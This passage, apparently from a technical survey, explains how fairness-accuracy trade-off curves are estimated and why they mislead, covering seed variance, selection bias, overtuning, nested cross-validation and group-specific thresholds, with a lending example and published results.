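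Ginjala and colleagues divide the ethnic gap by the overall error rate. They conclude that when two models are each trained once on 460 hours of speech, their gaps must differ by more than 0.30 to exceed the variation caused by random seeds. This threshold comes from six seeds and one family of large speech models, so it can't serve as a rule for loan classifiers.

Seeds matter much less in some settings. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) used three seeds on five tabular datasets, and results mostly varied little between seeds compared with the differences between methods. On Adult, one method reduced the demographic parity gap from 0.40 to 0.04. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) tested a fairness correction for early warning systems with 20 seeds, and no group's false positive rate moved by more than 0.005. The group sizes in the data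 determine which group the correction favours, and the seed can't affect those sizes. A new sample of people could still change the gaps, so stability across seeds does not mean that they are precise.

Results for small groups vary the most with the choice of split. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) used 20 random splits of COMPAS and Adult to compare a fixed limit on the difference in positive predictions with a test that accounts for group size. For one small group, the model exceeded the fixed limit in roughly half of the splits, so an auditor's verdict from a single split would have depended on chance. The size-adjusted test gave the same result on every split.

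Dividing the standard deviation across folds by the square root of the number of folds can underestimate the standard error, because it treats the folds as independent even though their training sets overlap. Baygin and colleagues illustrate this with 50 differences between two methods from repeated ten-fold cross-validation. The differences had a mean of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.040. The naive standard error is 0.006, which makes the mean difference look highly significant (p = 0.00006). A standard correction for the overlap raises the standard error to 0.014, and the difference is no longer significant (p = 0.09).

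### What to report with the curve

To compare two frontiers, readers need to know how each researcher combined the runs. In their checklist, Baygin and colleagues ask researchers to report the numbers of folds and repetitions, the seeds, the class counts in every partition and the rule for pooling results. They also advise saving the fold assignments and held-out predictions so that others can recompute the results under a different rule.

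To interpret a fairness frontier, readers also need the number of positives and negatives in each group, because the total size of a dataset can be misleading. Yalcin and colleagues' training data had 900,000 records but only 1,332 fraud cases among older customers. With ten folds, any comparison of how often the model catches fraud by older and younger customers would include only about 133 fraud cases from older customers per fold.

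For the lender, an adequate caption might read:

The search covered 200 configurations, each evaluated by five-fold cross-validation with three seeds. The folds were stratified by group and outcome. There were 50 repayers in the smaller group and 500 in the larger. For each seed, the error and the equal opportunity gap were calculated from the combined held-out predictions. Each point shows a configuration's average error and average absolute gap across the seeds, and the frontier was computed from these averages. Steps join the points on the frontier, with no randomizing between models. Bars show the lowest and highest gap across seeds.

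## Since 2022: why frontiers chosen on validation data fail on new data

Even a carefully computed frontier tends to look better than it is, because the developer uses the same held-out measurements to choose the configurations on the frontier and to report how good they are. A configuration can reach the frontier because it is good or because the held-out cases happened to suit it. The resulting error, called selection bias, grows with the number of configurations tried, since each one is another chance of a lucky result.

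### The smallest of a hundred gaps

Suppose a lender tries 100 configurations, all with a true equal opportunity gap of 0.10. The held-out data contain 50 repayers from the smaller group and 500 from the larger one, so each measured gap has a standard error of about 0.059. Assume the measurement errors are normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.8 between any two configurations. The smallest of the 100 measured signed gaps then averages about 0.034. A lender who picks that configuration will think it removes two thirds of the gap, but the gap on new applicants will still be 0.10.

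A correlation of 0.8 means that all the configurations share 80% of the error variance. The shared part moves all 100 gaps up or down together, so it gives no configuration an advantage. The remaining 20% differs between configurations and has a standard deviation of 0.059 × √0.2 ≈ 0.0264. The smallest of 100 independent normal draws lies about 2.51 standard deviations below the mean on average, and 2.51 × 0.0264 ≈ 0.066. The same calculation for other search lengths gives these averages:

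| Configurations tried | Smallest measured gap, correlation 0.8 | Smallest measured gap, independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 0.059 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 0.034 | −0.048 |
| 1,000 | 0.014 | −0.091 |

A negative value means that the model seems to favour the other group.

The errors are correlated because the lender measures every configuration on the same people. If the 50 repayers from the smaller group happen to include many with steady jobs and long credit records, nearly every model will approve more of them than it would in an average sample, and nearly every measured gap will be too small. Nagler, Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization*, derive this correlation for ordinary prediction losses. They show that, in large samples, the covariance between the validation errors of two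 configurations is the product of how far the configurations tend to do badly on the same cases and how much their validation sets overlap, which is completely when they share a single set.

Correlation therefore limits selection bias, but the shared error remains in every point. In the example, this error has a standard deviation of about 0.053, so the whole frontier can easily be 0.05 too low or too high.

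Selection can also make a trade-off appear where none exists. Suppose the 100 configurations have the same true error as well as the same true gap, so that the true frontier is a single point. If the chance errors in the two measures are unrelated, the average number of undominated configurations on validation data is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2. On a plot, these points slope downwards like any other frontier, and the fairest of them seems to be the least accurate, although all 100 configurations would do equally well on new data.

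### Models that trade places on test data

In 2022, Feurer and colleagues described two problems that can arise when a researcher measures a frontier's models again on test data. Some models may turn out to be dominated. Others may stay undominated but change order, so that a user who picked the fairer of two models gets the less fair one. Feurer and colleagues knew of no earlier discussion of either problem.

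Take the five frontier models from the earlier example and suppose that the test data give these results:

| Model | Validation error, gap | Test error, gap |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15, 0.12 | 0.17, 0.10 |
| B | 0.16, 0.07 | 0.16, 0.11 |
| F | 0.18, 0.06 | 0.18, 0.05 |
| D | 0.19, 0.03 | 0.20, 0.07 |
| E | 0.25, 0.02 | 0.25, 0.04 |

On the test data, A and B have switched positions, and F now dominates D. Dropping D and reporting the hypervolume of the other four would overstate what the search offers a user. A lender who wanted a gap of about 0.03 would have chosen D from the validation results, with no way of knowing that F would dominate it on the test data. Dropping such models after looking at the test data also rewards a search for returning every model it has trained, because the test data are then used to select among them.

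Feurer and colleagues instead compute two frontiers from the models that were undominated on validation data:

- The optimistic frontier contains the models that no other model in the set dominates on test data. Here these are A, B, F and E.
- The pessimistic frontier contains the models that dominate no other model in the set on test data. Here these are A, B, D and E.

With the reference point at an error of 0.30 and a fairness gap of 0.15, the hypervolume is 0.0165 on the validation data. On new data, the optimistic hypervolume is 0.0134 and the pessimistic one is 0.0114. Feurer and colleagues call the difference between these last two values, 0.0020 here, the approximation gap. It describes how much the hypervolume depends on whether the user happens to pick the models that still perform well on new data.

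The approximation gap can be zero even when models perform differently on new data than they did on validation data. The swap between A and B adds nothing to the gap, because both models stay undominated. The gap would also be zero if every model on the frontier got worse by the same amount.

To see whether the problem occurs in practice, Feurer and colleagues tuned a random forest and a linear model on the German credit data by random search. They used 600 of the 1,000 records for training, 200 for validation and 200 for testing. The objectives were precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) and recall. The table gives the hypervolumes:

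| Configurations | Forest, validation | Forest, pessimistic | Forest, optimistic | Linear, validation | Linear, pessimistic | Linear, optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5660 | 0.5651 | 0.5833 | 0.5804 | 0.5970 | 0.5989 |
| 100 | 0.6357 | 0.5972 | 0.6128 | 0.5943 | 0.5628 | 0.5798 |
| 200 | 0.6426 | 0.6060 | 0.6272 | 0.6330 | 0.5860 | 0.5994 |
| 500 | 0.6563 | 0.5721 | 0.6382 | 0.6340 | 0.5641 | 0.5918 |

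The validation hypervolume never falls during a search, because adding models cannot remove area. For the random forest, it rose from 0.6426 to 0.6563 between 200 and 500 configurations, while the pessimistic hypervolume on test data fell from 0.6060 to 0.5721. The optimistic test hypervolume rose, so the longer search had found some models that were better and some that looked better only on validation data. For the linear model, both test hypervolumes fell between 200 and 500 configurations.

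The two frontiers also allow a cautious comparison of learning methods, in which one method counts as better only if its pessimistic hypervolume exceeds the other's optimistic hypervolume. By this rule, the linear model is better after 50 configurations, the random forest is better after 100 and 200, and neither is better after 500. (Feurer and colleagues call the result at 100 undecided, but their figures satisfy the rule.) Judged by the validation figures alone, the forest would have been ahead at 500 too.

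The experiment used one dataset with one split, and the test figures are noisy too. About 60 of the 200 test cases are positive, so a recall of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.05, and part of the approximation gap must come from the test sample itself. Feurer and colleagues left measurement noise, cross-validation and fairness objectives to later work, so the experiment bears on fairness only by analogy. The analogy is reasonable because a fairness gap depends on even fewer people than recall does. Cruz and colleagues reported in 2020 that FB-auto's fairness on COMPAS collapsed between validation and test data, which fits the same pattern.

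### Overtuning

For a search with a single objective, the corresponding question is whether searching longer can lead to a worse model. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) formally define this problem in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*. At any point in a search, the incumbent is the configuration with the best validation result so far. Overtuning is the incumbent's true error minus the lowest true error of any incumbent up to that point. They distinguish it from meta-overfitting, which is the incumbent's true error minus its validation error.

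Suppose a search has three favourites in turn:

| Favourite | Validation error | True error |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Second | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Third | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The overtuning is 0.01, because the search dropped a better configuration, and the meta-overfitting is 0.03. Dividing the overtuning by the largest true improvement over the first favourite (0.02) gives a relative overtuning of 0.5, so the search lost half of that improvement. A value above 1 means the search ended with a configuration worse than the first favourite.

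Schneider and colleagues computed this measure for the published records of seven large tuning studies. They left out the 38.5% of runs in which tuning had improved the test result by less than 0.001. About 60% of the remaining runs had no overtuning, and in about 10% the relative overtuning exceeded 1. One study had almost no overtuning, but in two others it occurred in more than half of the runs.

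They then looked for causes in 14,400 random searches of 500 configurations each, on ten datasets with two outcome classes. The chance of overtuning rose through most of the search and then levelled off. Their statistical model implies the following changes in the odds of any overtuning, each with the other factors held fixed:

| Change | Odds of overtuning |
|---|---|
| 5,000 records instead of 500 | 47% lower |
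| Five-fold cross-validation instead of one validation split | 25% lower |
| Five-fold cross-validation repeated five times instead of one split | 38% lower |
| CatBoost (boosted decision trees) instead of a penalized linear model | five times as high |

Bayesian optimization overtuned slightly more often than random search, but by a smaller amount when it did.

However, Schneider and colleagues cite a large study of Kaggle prediction contests that found little overfitting, even though entrants repeatedly submit models to the same public test set. Severe overtuning was also the exception in their own results. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) adds that the effect may appear only after a search has tried many configurations, and describes it as an open problem.

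None of these measurements concerns a fairness gap. Schneider and colleagues also consider meta-overfitting a side issue, because a search needs validation results only to rank configurations. That holds for someone who wants one good model, but meta-overfitting matters as much as overtuning to someone reading a frontier. That reader uses the numbers themselves, for example to judge whether to give up two points of accuracy to reduce the gap from 0.07 to 0.03.

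### Fairness that exists only in the training data

Selection bias arises when a developer compares finished models. A method that builds fairness into training can fail before that comparison, because the model can overfit the fairness target on its training data just as it can overfit the labels.

In the extreme case, a classifier gets every training example right. Its equal opportunity and equalized odds gaps on those examples are then zero, so a training method that penalizes these gaps has nothing left to correct.

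Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *OxonFair*, a paper on a fairness toolkit, produced this failure with ordinary tabular data. They applied a Fairlearn method that enforces equal opportunity on the training data to three tree-based classifiers with default settings. They compared it with their own toolkit, which adjusts a trained classifier's decisions using held-out validation data. The table gives equal opportunity gaps in percentage points:

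| Classifier and data | Fairlearn, training | Fairlearn, test | OxonFair, validation | OxonFair, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, Adult | 0 | 8.8 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Random forest, Adult | 0 | 7.5 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| XGBoost, heart attack patients | 0 | 11.8 | 0.6 | 2.9 |

All three Fairlearn models had a training accuracy of 100%. Tuning the depth of the trees would probably have prevented the worst of this overfitting, so the comparison reflects the default settings more than the limits of the Fairlearn method. The last two rows show that using held-out data does not fully solve the problem, because the gap for the forest and XGBoost was still larger on the test data than on the data used to reduce it.

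Large neural networks come close to this extreme routinely. Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, trained networks to detect five conditions in chest X-rays, with and without fairness penalties. They measured the difference between men and women in AUC, the probability that the model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. These are averages over the five conditions:

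| Penalty during training | Training gap | Validation gap | Test gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Difference in loss between the sexes | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| Equalized odds | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Ratio of positive predictions | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |

The penalties in this table probably did very little. The training gap was almost zero without any penalty, and the validation gap was about 0.01 or less in every row, measured on about 45,000 images that these networks had not trained on. Cherepanova and colleagues conclude from the test column that penalties can make a network less fair, but the test set had only 234 images. Applying the penalties to held-out images didn't help either. The test gaps were then between 0.054 and 0.091, though these also come from only 234 images.

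Their face recognition experiment is more convincing. They trained a network to separate women's faces from one another by a wider margin, because the standard network identified women less accurately than men. On validation data, the accuracy gap fell from 6.3 to 1.4 percentage points. On test data, it rose from 4.2 to 8.1, and accuracy for women fell from 90.7% to 85.7%. The validation set contained new photographs of people in the training set, while the test set contained only new people. Held-out data can reveal overfitting only if they differ from the training data in the same way that future cases will.

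In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks on between 250 and 2,500 COMPAS records and subtracted the fairness gap on training data from the gap on test data. The difference was largest with the fewest records. Compared with ordinary training, some fairness penalties reduced it slightly and others doubled it.

They also proved upper bounds on the average difference. For demographic parity, the bound grows with how much the trained model reveals about the particular people in its training data, and with

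1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2)

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of people in the two groups. With 1,000 people, this sum is 0.0040 if the groups are equal and 0.0109 if they number 900 and 100, so the second dataset has a bound 2.7 times as high for a model that reveals equally much. For equalized odds, the smallest combination of group and outcome takes the place of the group sizes. A lender with thousands of applicants but only 40 defaulters in one group has a weak guarantee, and those 40 determine it.

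As a remedy based on the bound, Laakom and colleagues drew half of each training batch from each group. With one penalty and gender as the protected attribute, this cut the demographic parity gap on test data from 0.098 to 0.008 with 2,500 training records, but only from 0.101 to 0.059 with 250. With another penalty, it made little difference at any training set size. They describe the improvement as tenfold, but it was that large only in the best cases. Since balancing the batches helped least where overfitting was worst, it probably works mainly by making the penalty more effective during training.

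Models too simple to memorize their training data also miss their fairness targets. In *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models*, Panero, Wit and Scutari (2026) used regression models with a cap on the share of explanatory power that may come from race, sex and age. They split each of many bootstrap samples of the data into training and validation parts, refitted the model on many resamples of the training part, and measured the unfairness of each refitted model on the validation part. The results centred close to the cap, so some exceeded it. A developer who must stay under a limit therefore has to set the cap below that limit.

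The method suits simple models better than flexible ones. It splits the data after resampling, so copies of the same person's record can land in both the training and validation sets, and a model that memorizes records would then look fairer than it is.

Panero and colleagues also found that neighbouring points on a trade-off curve may represent statistically indistinguishable models. On COMPAS, with 5,855 defendants, the models with caps of 0.2 and 0.5 had overlapping intervals for their coefficients, although the estimates were far apart. On a dataset of 20,800 law students, the intervals were narrow enough to distinguish models with neighbouring caps.

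### A test set used once

The simplest remedy for selection bias is for the developer to choose one configuration and then measure it on a separate test set. The test result has no selection bias, because a configuration that was lucky on the validation data is no more likely to be lucky on the test data.

The test result stays unbiased only if the developer doesn't use it to choose again. Suppose the lender measures five frontier models on a test set with 50 repayers in one group and 500 in the other, all five have a true gap of 0.10, and the lender adopts the one with the smallest measured gap. With the same correlation as before, that measured gap averages 0.069. The lender has used the test set as a second validation set, which brings back almost half of the original bias. The lender can still publish test results for all five models if it chose among them before seeing the results.

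The main drawback of a separate test set is the amount of data it needs. If the smaller group has 50 repayers, a test set with 20% of the records contains about 10 of them, and the standard error of the gap is about 0.13. Such a test can't distinguish a gap of 0.05 from one of 0.20. Setting these records aside also leaves the search with less data for training and validation.

### Nested cross-validation

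Nested cross-validation lets every record serve as test data once, at the price of much more computation. For the lender it could work like this:

1. Divide the data into five outer folds, stratified by group and outcome.
2. Set one outer fold aside and run the complete search on the other four. Inside those four, use ordinary five-fold cross-validation to measure each configuration.
3. Choose a configuration by a rule fixed in advance, such as the lowest error among configurations with a measured gap of at most 0.05.
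4. Train that configuration on all four folds and record its decisions for the people in the outer fold.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each of the other outer folds, then compute the error and the gap from the combined decisions.

The search must not use any data from the outer fold, so any step that learns from data, such as selecting features or setting a decision threshold, belongs inside step 2. With 200 configurations, the procedure trains 200 × 5 × 5 = 5,000 models plus the five in step 4, compared with 1,000 for an ordinary search.

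The outcome might be as follows, with all gaps favouring the same group:

| Outer fold | Configuration chosen | Gap in the search | Gap on the outer fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Boosted trees, depth 6 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 2 | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 3 | Boosted trees, depth 9 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| 4 | Random forest | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 5 | Boosted trees, depth 6 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Average | | 0.042 | 0.080 |

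The five searches chose four different configurations, so the figure of 0.08 describes the search procedure rather than any one model. It estimates the average gap a developer would get by searching these 200 configurations on similar data and picking by this rule. To get a model to use, the lender runs the search once more on all the data, which means training another 1,000 models. The chosen model may be better or worse than the average, and no data remain to check it. Because it trains on more data than the models in the outer folds did, the estimated gap may be slightly too high.

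The same limitation makes nested cross-validation hard to plot, because each outer fold has its own frontier and no point on one corresponds to a particular point on another. The lender can instead apply several rules to the same five searches, with limits on the gap of, say, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10. Each rule gives one point, which shows the error and gap that a developer who sets that limit can expect. The only extra computation is the retraining in step 4. If the limits of 0.02 and 0.05 lead to the same gap on new people, the validation data are too noisy to distinguish between them.

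Robertson and colleagues used nested cross-validation in their search over several fairness metrics. One of their datasets, German credit, has 1,000 people, 31% of them in the smaller group. With five outer folds, each fold would contain about 62 people from that group, so the gap between groups in a single fold would mean little and only the combined gap would be informative.

### Reducing the luck in the search

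Test sets and nested cross-validation measure how much worse a frontier chosen on validation data performs on new data. Other remedies are meant to reduce this gap by making the validation results less noisy or by changing how the search uses them.

More validation data for the smaller group has the most direct effect. If the lender had 200 repayers from that group instead of 50, the standard error of the gap would fall from 0.059 to 0.032, and the smallest of 100 measured gaps would average 0.064 instead of 0.034. Collecting data on new people costs money and takes time. Moving people from the training data avoids this but leaves the model with fewer examples of the group that already has the fewest. A lender who holds out a larger share of one group must also reweight the overall error, though the rates within each group need no correction. Cross-validation avoids having to choose by using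 everyone for both training and validation. Nagler and colleagues calculate that the noise variance of a single split with 20% of the data is five times that of cross-validation. Repeating the cross-validation with new folds reduces the noise a little further, but the number of people stays the same.

Another remedy, reshuffling, gives each configuration its own random split into training and validation data. This makes it less likely that chance will favour the same kind of configuration throughout the search, as it can with one fixed split. Nagler and colleagues tested reshuffling with random searches of 500 configurations. When they judged models by AUC, reshuffled single splits produced final models about as good as those from five-fold cross-validation, with a fifth of the model fits. Reshuffling made little difference to cross-validation itself, as their theory predicts, because every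 record is used for validation whatever the folds. On small datasets, reshuffling usually made results worse when they judged models by log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

Schneider and colleagues reanalysed those runs. With all settings pooled, reshuffling made overtuning slightly more common. With single splits and AUC as the metric, it cut the odds of overtuning by about 23%, but it also widened the difference between validation and test results. The example of the 100 configurations shows why the difference widens. If each configuration had its own random fifth of the data, the correlation between their errors would fall from 0.8 to about 0.16, and the smallest measured gap would average −0.036 instead of 0.034. Reshuffling can therefore help a developer choose a model while making the validation figures even less suitable for plotting. Neither study tested reshuffling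 on a fairness gap.

Stopping a search early gives configurations fewer chances to score well by luck. One published rule stops a Bayesian search when the expected further improvement is small compared with the noise in the cross-validation results. In the runs that Schneider and colleagues examined, this rule reduced the size of overtuning, where any occurred, by roughly a quarter. They call the effect comparably small, partly because cross-validation and Bayesian optimization had already reduced overtuning. A search that stops too soon also misses better configurations, and the rule needs an estimate of the noise, which no method can provide without bias under cross-validation. The rule was designed for a single objective, so a developer would have to adapt it to a frontier.

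A developer can also keep a separate selection set for choosing among the final candidates. Schneider and colleagues describe a study of 118 datasets in which this led to worse models, because the search had less data.

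## Since 2023: separate thresholds on one accurate model, and the best achievable frontier

The searches described so far train hundreds or thousands of models and keep the undominated ones. Cruz and Hardt (2023) challenged the need for such large searches in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*. They took the most accurate model they could find, regardless of its fairness gap, and varied the score each group needed for a positive decision. The resulting curve matched or dominated every other model they trained.

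Setting a separate threshold for each group is a form of post-processing, which changes a trained model's decisions without retraining it. Hardt and colleagues proposed the approach in 2016, with rules that use only the model's score, the person's group and, where necessary, a random draw. Post-processing suits developers who cannot retrain a model because, as Narla mentions, a vendor retrains it on its own schedule or an online service returns only its predictions.

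### Why separate thresholds can be optimal

Suppose the lender knows each applicant's true probability of repaying, p, given everything on the application. Approving the applicant is a mistake with probability 1 − p, and rejecting them is a mistake with probability p. A lender who cares only about accuracy should approve everyone with p above 1/2.

Now let the lender minimize error + λ × demographic parity gap. There are 1,000 applicants, 800 in group 1 and 200 in group 0, and group 1 has the higher approval rate. Approving one more applicant changes the expected error rate by (1 − 2p)/1,000. It also widens the gap by 1/800 if the applicant belongs to group 1, or narrows it by 1/200 if the applicant belongs to group 0. The lender should approve whenever the total change is negative:

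- group 1: (1 − 2p)/1,000 + λ/800 < 0
- group 0: (1 − 2p)/1,000 − λ/200 < 0

With λ = 0.05, the thresholds are about 0.531 for group 1 and 0.375 for group 0. For a group a (coded 0 or 1) with population share π_a, the threshold is

1/2 + (2a − 1)λ / (2π_a)

Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, take this formula from earlier work and give a similar one for equal opportunity:

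1 / (2 − (2a − 1)λ / π₁ₐ)

Here π₁ₐ is the share of all applicants who belong to group a and repay. If 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0 repay, these shares are 0.48 and 0.08, and λ = 0.05 gives thresholds of 0.527 and 0.381.

Under demographic parity, the smaller group's threshold moves four times as far, because one approval changes its approval rate four times as much. At the two thresholds, narrowing the gap by 0.01 adds half an expected mistake among the 1,000 applicants, whichever group's decisions change. Approving a group 0 applicant with p = 0.375 adds 0.25 expected mistakes and narrows the gap by 0.005, while rejecting a group 1 applicant with p = 0.531 adds about 0.06 and narrows it by 0.00125.

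A single model therefore gives a whole curve. Suppose p is spread evenly between 0.2 and 1 in group 1 and between 0 and 0.8 in group 0:

| λ | Threshold, group 1 | Threshold, group 0 | Error | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.2875 | 0.250 |
| 0.02 | 0.513 | 0.450 | 0.2883 | 0.172 |
| 0.05 | 0.531 | 0.375 | 0.2924 | 0.055 |
| 0.064 | 0.540 | 0.340 | 0.2955 | 0.000 |

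The first reduction in the gap, from 0.250 to 0.172, adds less than 0.001 to the error. The last, from 0.055 to zero, is smaller but adds about 0.003. The lender first changes the decisions that add the least error per unit of gap closed, so each further unit adds more error. This makes the curve convex, so varying λ can reach every point on it.

No other rule based on the same information does better than a separate threshold for each group. A rule that isn't a threshold within each group must reject somebody while approving a less creditworthy member of the same group. Swapping those two decisions leaves both groups' approval rates unchanged and reduces the expected number of mistakes. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) uses a more general version of this swap to prove that the best rules are group-specific thresholds for a wide range of fairness measures. The proof covers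 measures that yield a single score, so it leaves out equalized odds, which compares two rates.

### Thresholds that favour lower scores

Wilms and Heitz also show that the best rule can select people below a threshold instead of above it. In one of their examples, the fairness gap is the difference between two groups in average benefit, instead of the difference in positive decisions. The example could describe a hospital treatment that is worth +1 to a sick patient and −1 to a healthy one, because of its side effects. The hospital gains 1 for each sick patient it treats and loses 0.5 for each healthy one.

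In their artificial population, the best rule for any gap below 0.18 treated members of group 1 only if their probability of being sick was *below* a threshold. The rule has to lower the average benefit of the better-off group with as little loss to the hospital as possible, and it does this by refusing the patients who need the treatment most. When the hospital refuses a patient who is certainly sick, it loses 1 and the group's total benefit falls by 1. When it refuses a patient with a 60% chance of being sick, it loses 0.4 but the benefit falls by only 0.2, so the hospital loses twice as much for each unit of reduction.

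Few people would call that rule fair, even though it lies on the frontier. Plain demographic parity avoids this problem, because every approval counts the same and the best rules always favour higher scores.

### Equalized odds and a limit on the gap

As a group's threshold varies, its true and false positive rates trace out an ROC curve. Exact equalized odds requires every group to have the same two rates, but the groups' curves may not meet at a useful point. The lender then has to decide some cases at random in the group whose repayment the model predicts better.

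If the model gives only a yes or a no, the method of Hardt and colleagues approves each person at random, with a probability that depends on the model's decision and the person's group, as *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) describes. This version assumes that the developer knows everyone's true group.

Cruz and Hardt worked out how to let the true positive rate and the false positive rate each differ by up to r between any two groups. Their method chooses each group's pair of rates from the region under that group's ROC curve to minimize the total loss from mistakes. The loss and the limits are linear, so a standard solver finds the best solution, usually within seconds. In their illustration, exact equality required some random decisions, but r = 0.05 required none.

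### Unprocessing and the test on 11,000 models

According to Cruz and Hardt, two errors had distorted earlier comparisons with post-processing. Researchers usually made post-processing equalize the groups exactly, while the competing methods left some gap, which is easier. They also compared methods built on different underlying models, so a method could look better because its underlying model was better.

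Cruz and Hardt introduced "unprocessing" to correct the second error. It takes any trained model, including one trained for fairness, and sets group thresholds to maximize accuracy with no limit on the gap. Suppose an ordinary model has an accuracy of 0.82 and a gap of 0.20, while a fairness-trained model has an accuracy of 0.80 and a gap of 0.05, so neither dominates the other. If unprocessing raises the second model's accuracy only to 0.81, its scores are less informative than the first model's. Cruz and Hardt would then expect the first model to be at least as accurate as the second when its thresholds are set to reduce its gap to 0.05.

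Unprocessing should barely change a model trained only for accuracy. Cruz and Hardt prove that if scores are calibrated within each group, the same threshold is best for every group:

cost of a wrong approval / (cost of a wrong approval + cost of a wrong rejection)

With equal costs it is 1/2. If a default costs three times as much as a missed customer, it is 3/4.

They ran the comparison on five prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, a large US census survey, with between 0.6 and 2.3 million records each. The tasks included predicting income, employment and health insurance coverage. The protected attribute was race, first with four groups and then with only the two largest. A smaller medical survey of 49,075 people brought the total to 11 evaluation tasks. The study covered 20 algorithm pairings:

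- four ordinary learning methods: gradient boosting (the family that includes LightGBM and XGBoost), random forests, neural networks and logistic regression
- sixteen pairings of a fairness method with one of these learners

For each pairing they trained 50 random configurations, for a total of 1,000 models per task and 11,000 in all. For each task, they unprocessed every model on validation data and picked the most accurate one. They then limited the equalized odds gap to a series of values 0.01 apart, computed that model's best thresholds under each limit, and compared the resulting curve with all 1,000 original models on test data.

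On every task, the curve from the single model matched or dominated all the others within 95% confidence intervals. It also took far less computation to produce. Exponentiated gradient, one of the two strongest fairness methods in the study, took at least ten times as long to train as plain gradient boosting.

Cruz and Hardt point out that this was predictable from theory, because Hardt and colleagues had already proved that post-processing a model's scores is close to optimal if the scores are close to the true probabilities. Gradient boosting probably produces such scores on large tables of survey data.

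The result is strong evidence about datasets of this kind, but several details limit what it shows:

- With two groups, the most accurate model had an equalized odds gap below 0.01 on two of the five census tasks before any correction. These tasks hardly test a fairness method.
- On three of the five census tasks with four groups, the most accurate model had been trained with a fairness method, whose effect on the decisions Cruz and Hardt then undid. They infer that the method had happened to produce more accurate scores. A developer who trained only ordinary models would have started from a slightly worse one.
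- The only ordinary hyperparameter search in the comparison was 50 random configurations for each of four learners. Cruz and Hardt meant these to stand in for approaches such as the 2021 bank-fraud study, but a directed search with thousands of configurations would have been a harder test.

Finding the accurate model still requires a search, but that search optimizes only accuracy, measured on everyone in the validation data. This avoids choosing among hundreds of models by their noisy fairness gaps.

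Noise also affects the thresholds the developer sets. With the earlier example's 50 repayers in one group and 500 in the other, thresholds that close the measured gap on validation data would still leave a true gap averaging about 0.05. Even the smallest census dataset had about 120,000 validation records. The medical survey had 10,020, and its confidence intervals were the widest in the study. Cruz and Hardt left out COMPAS and German credit because of flaws in the data and, for German credit, its small size. Their results are therefore weak evidence about datasets as small as those.

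### Models that do not use group membership

Separate thresholds require the lender to know each applicant's group when deciding and to treat applicants differently because of it. The law may forbid that, and many lenders don't have the information. A hyperparameter search can instead train models that don't use group membership, which is then needed only to measure the gaps between groups.

The two approaches then produce frontiers for different classes of model. The class that is allowed to use group membership includes every model that ignores it, so its population frontier is at least as good. If a threshold curve lies beyond the frontier from a group-blind search, the difference may come from knowing the group, from shortcomings of the search, or from both. A lender who is not allowed to use group membership can treat the threshold curve as an outer limit but can't choose a point on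 it.

The same derivation also gives the best group-blind rule. If an applicant belongs to group 1 with probability q, judging by the other features, approving the applicant changes the gap by q/800 − (1 − q)/200 on average. The best threshold is then the average of the two group thresholds, weighted by q. With λ = 0.05:

| Probability of belonging to group 1 | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.531 |
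| 0.95 | 0.523 |
| 0.80 | 0.500 |
| 0.40 | 0.438 |
| 0.00 | 0.375 |

An applicant whose features are typical of group 0 gets a lower threshold, whatever their actual group. The better the features reveal the group, the closer this rule comes to separate thresholds. In the experiments in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024), post-processing usually reached higher fairness when the model used group membership, because the model could then predict the group better.

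The same work describes a practical drawback of its method. If a lender later wants to approve more people overall, shifting the thresholds does not preserve fairness, so the lender has to repeat the post-processing.

### An in-training method that imitates group thresholds

Wilms and Heitz used the Adult dataset and demographic parity to compare separate thresholds with Liu and Vicente's multi-gradient method, which builds fairness into training. For the threshold curve, they trained a logistic regression on 5,000 records without the protected attribute, tried 100 thresholds for each group, and kept the undominated pairs among the 10,000 combinations. They ran Liu and Vicente's code with its original settings on the same data split, with 40,222 test records.

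The threshold curve clearly dominated the in-training method's curve. This might be because the thresholds used group membership and the in-training method did not. To check, Wilms and Heitz sorted people into 25 bins by estimated probability of a high income and, within each bin, calculated the share of each group that got a positive decision.

At the most accurate end of the curves, both methods treated the two groups alike, with a cutoff near 0.5. Knowing the group gave no advantage there, yet the in-training method was still less accurate. Wilms and Heitz attribute this to its cutoff, which was gradual, whereas the best rule has a sharp one. Part of that gradual shape, though not the difference in accuracy, may arise because they binned everyone by the scores of their own logistic regression, and a sharp cutoff on one model's score looks gradual when plotted against another's.

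At a gap of 0.05, the in-training method had in effect learned a lower threshold for one group and a higher one for the other without access to the protected attribute, as the group-blind formula predicts when other features reveal the group. This result complicates the legal objection to separate thresholds. Wilms and Heitz ask whether, if explicit group thresholds count as discriminatory, a model that reproduces them through other features should too.

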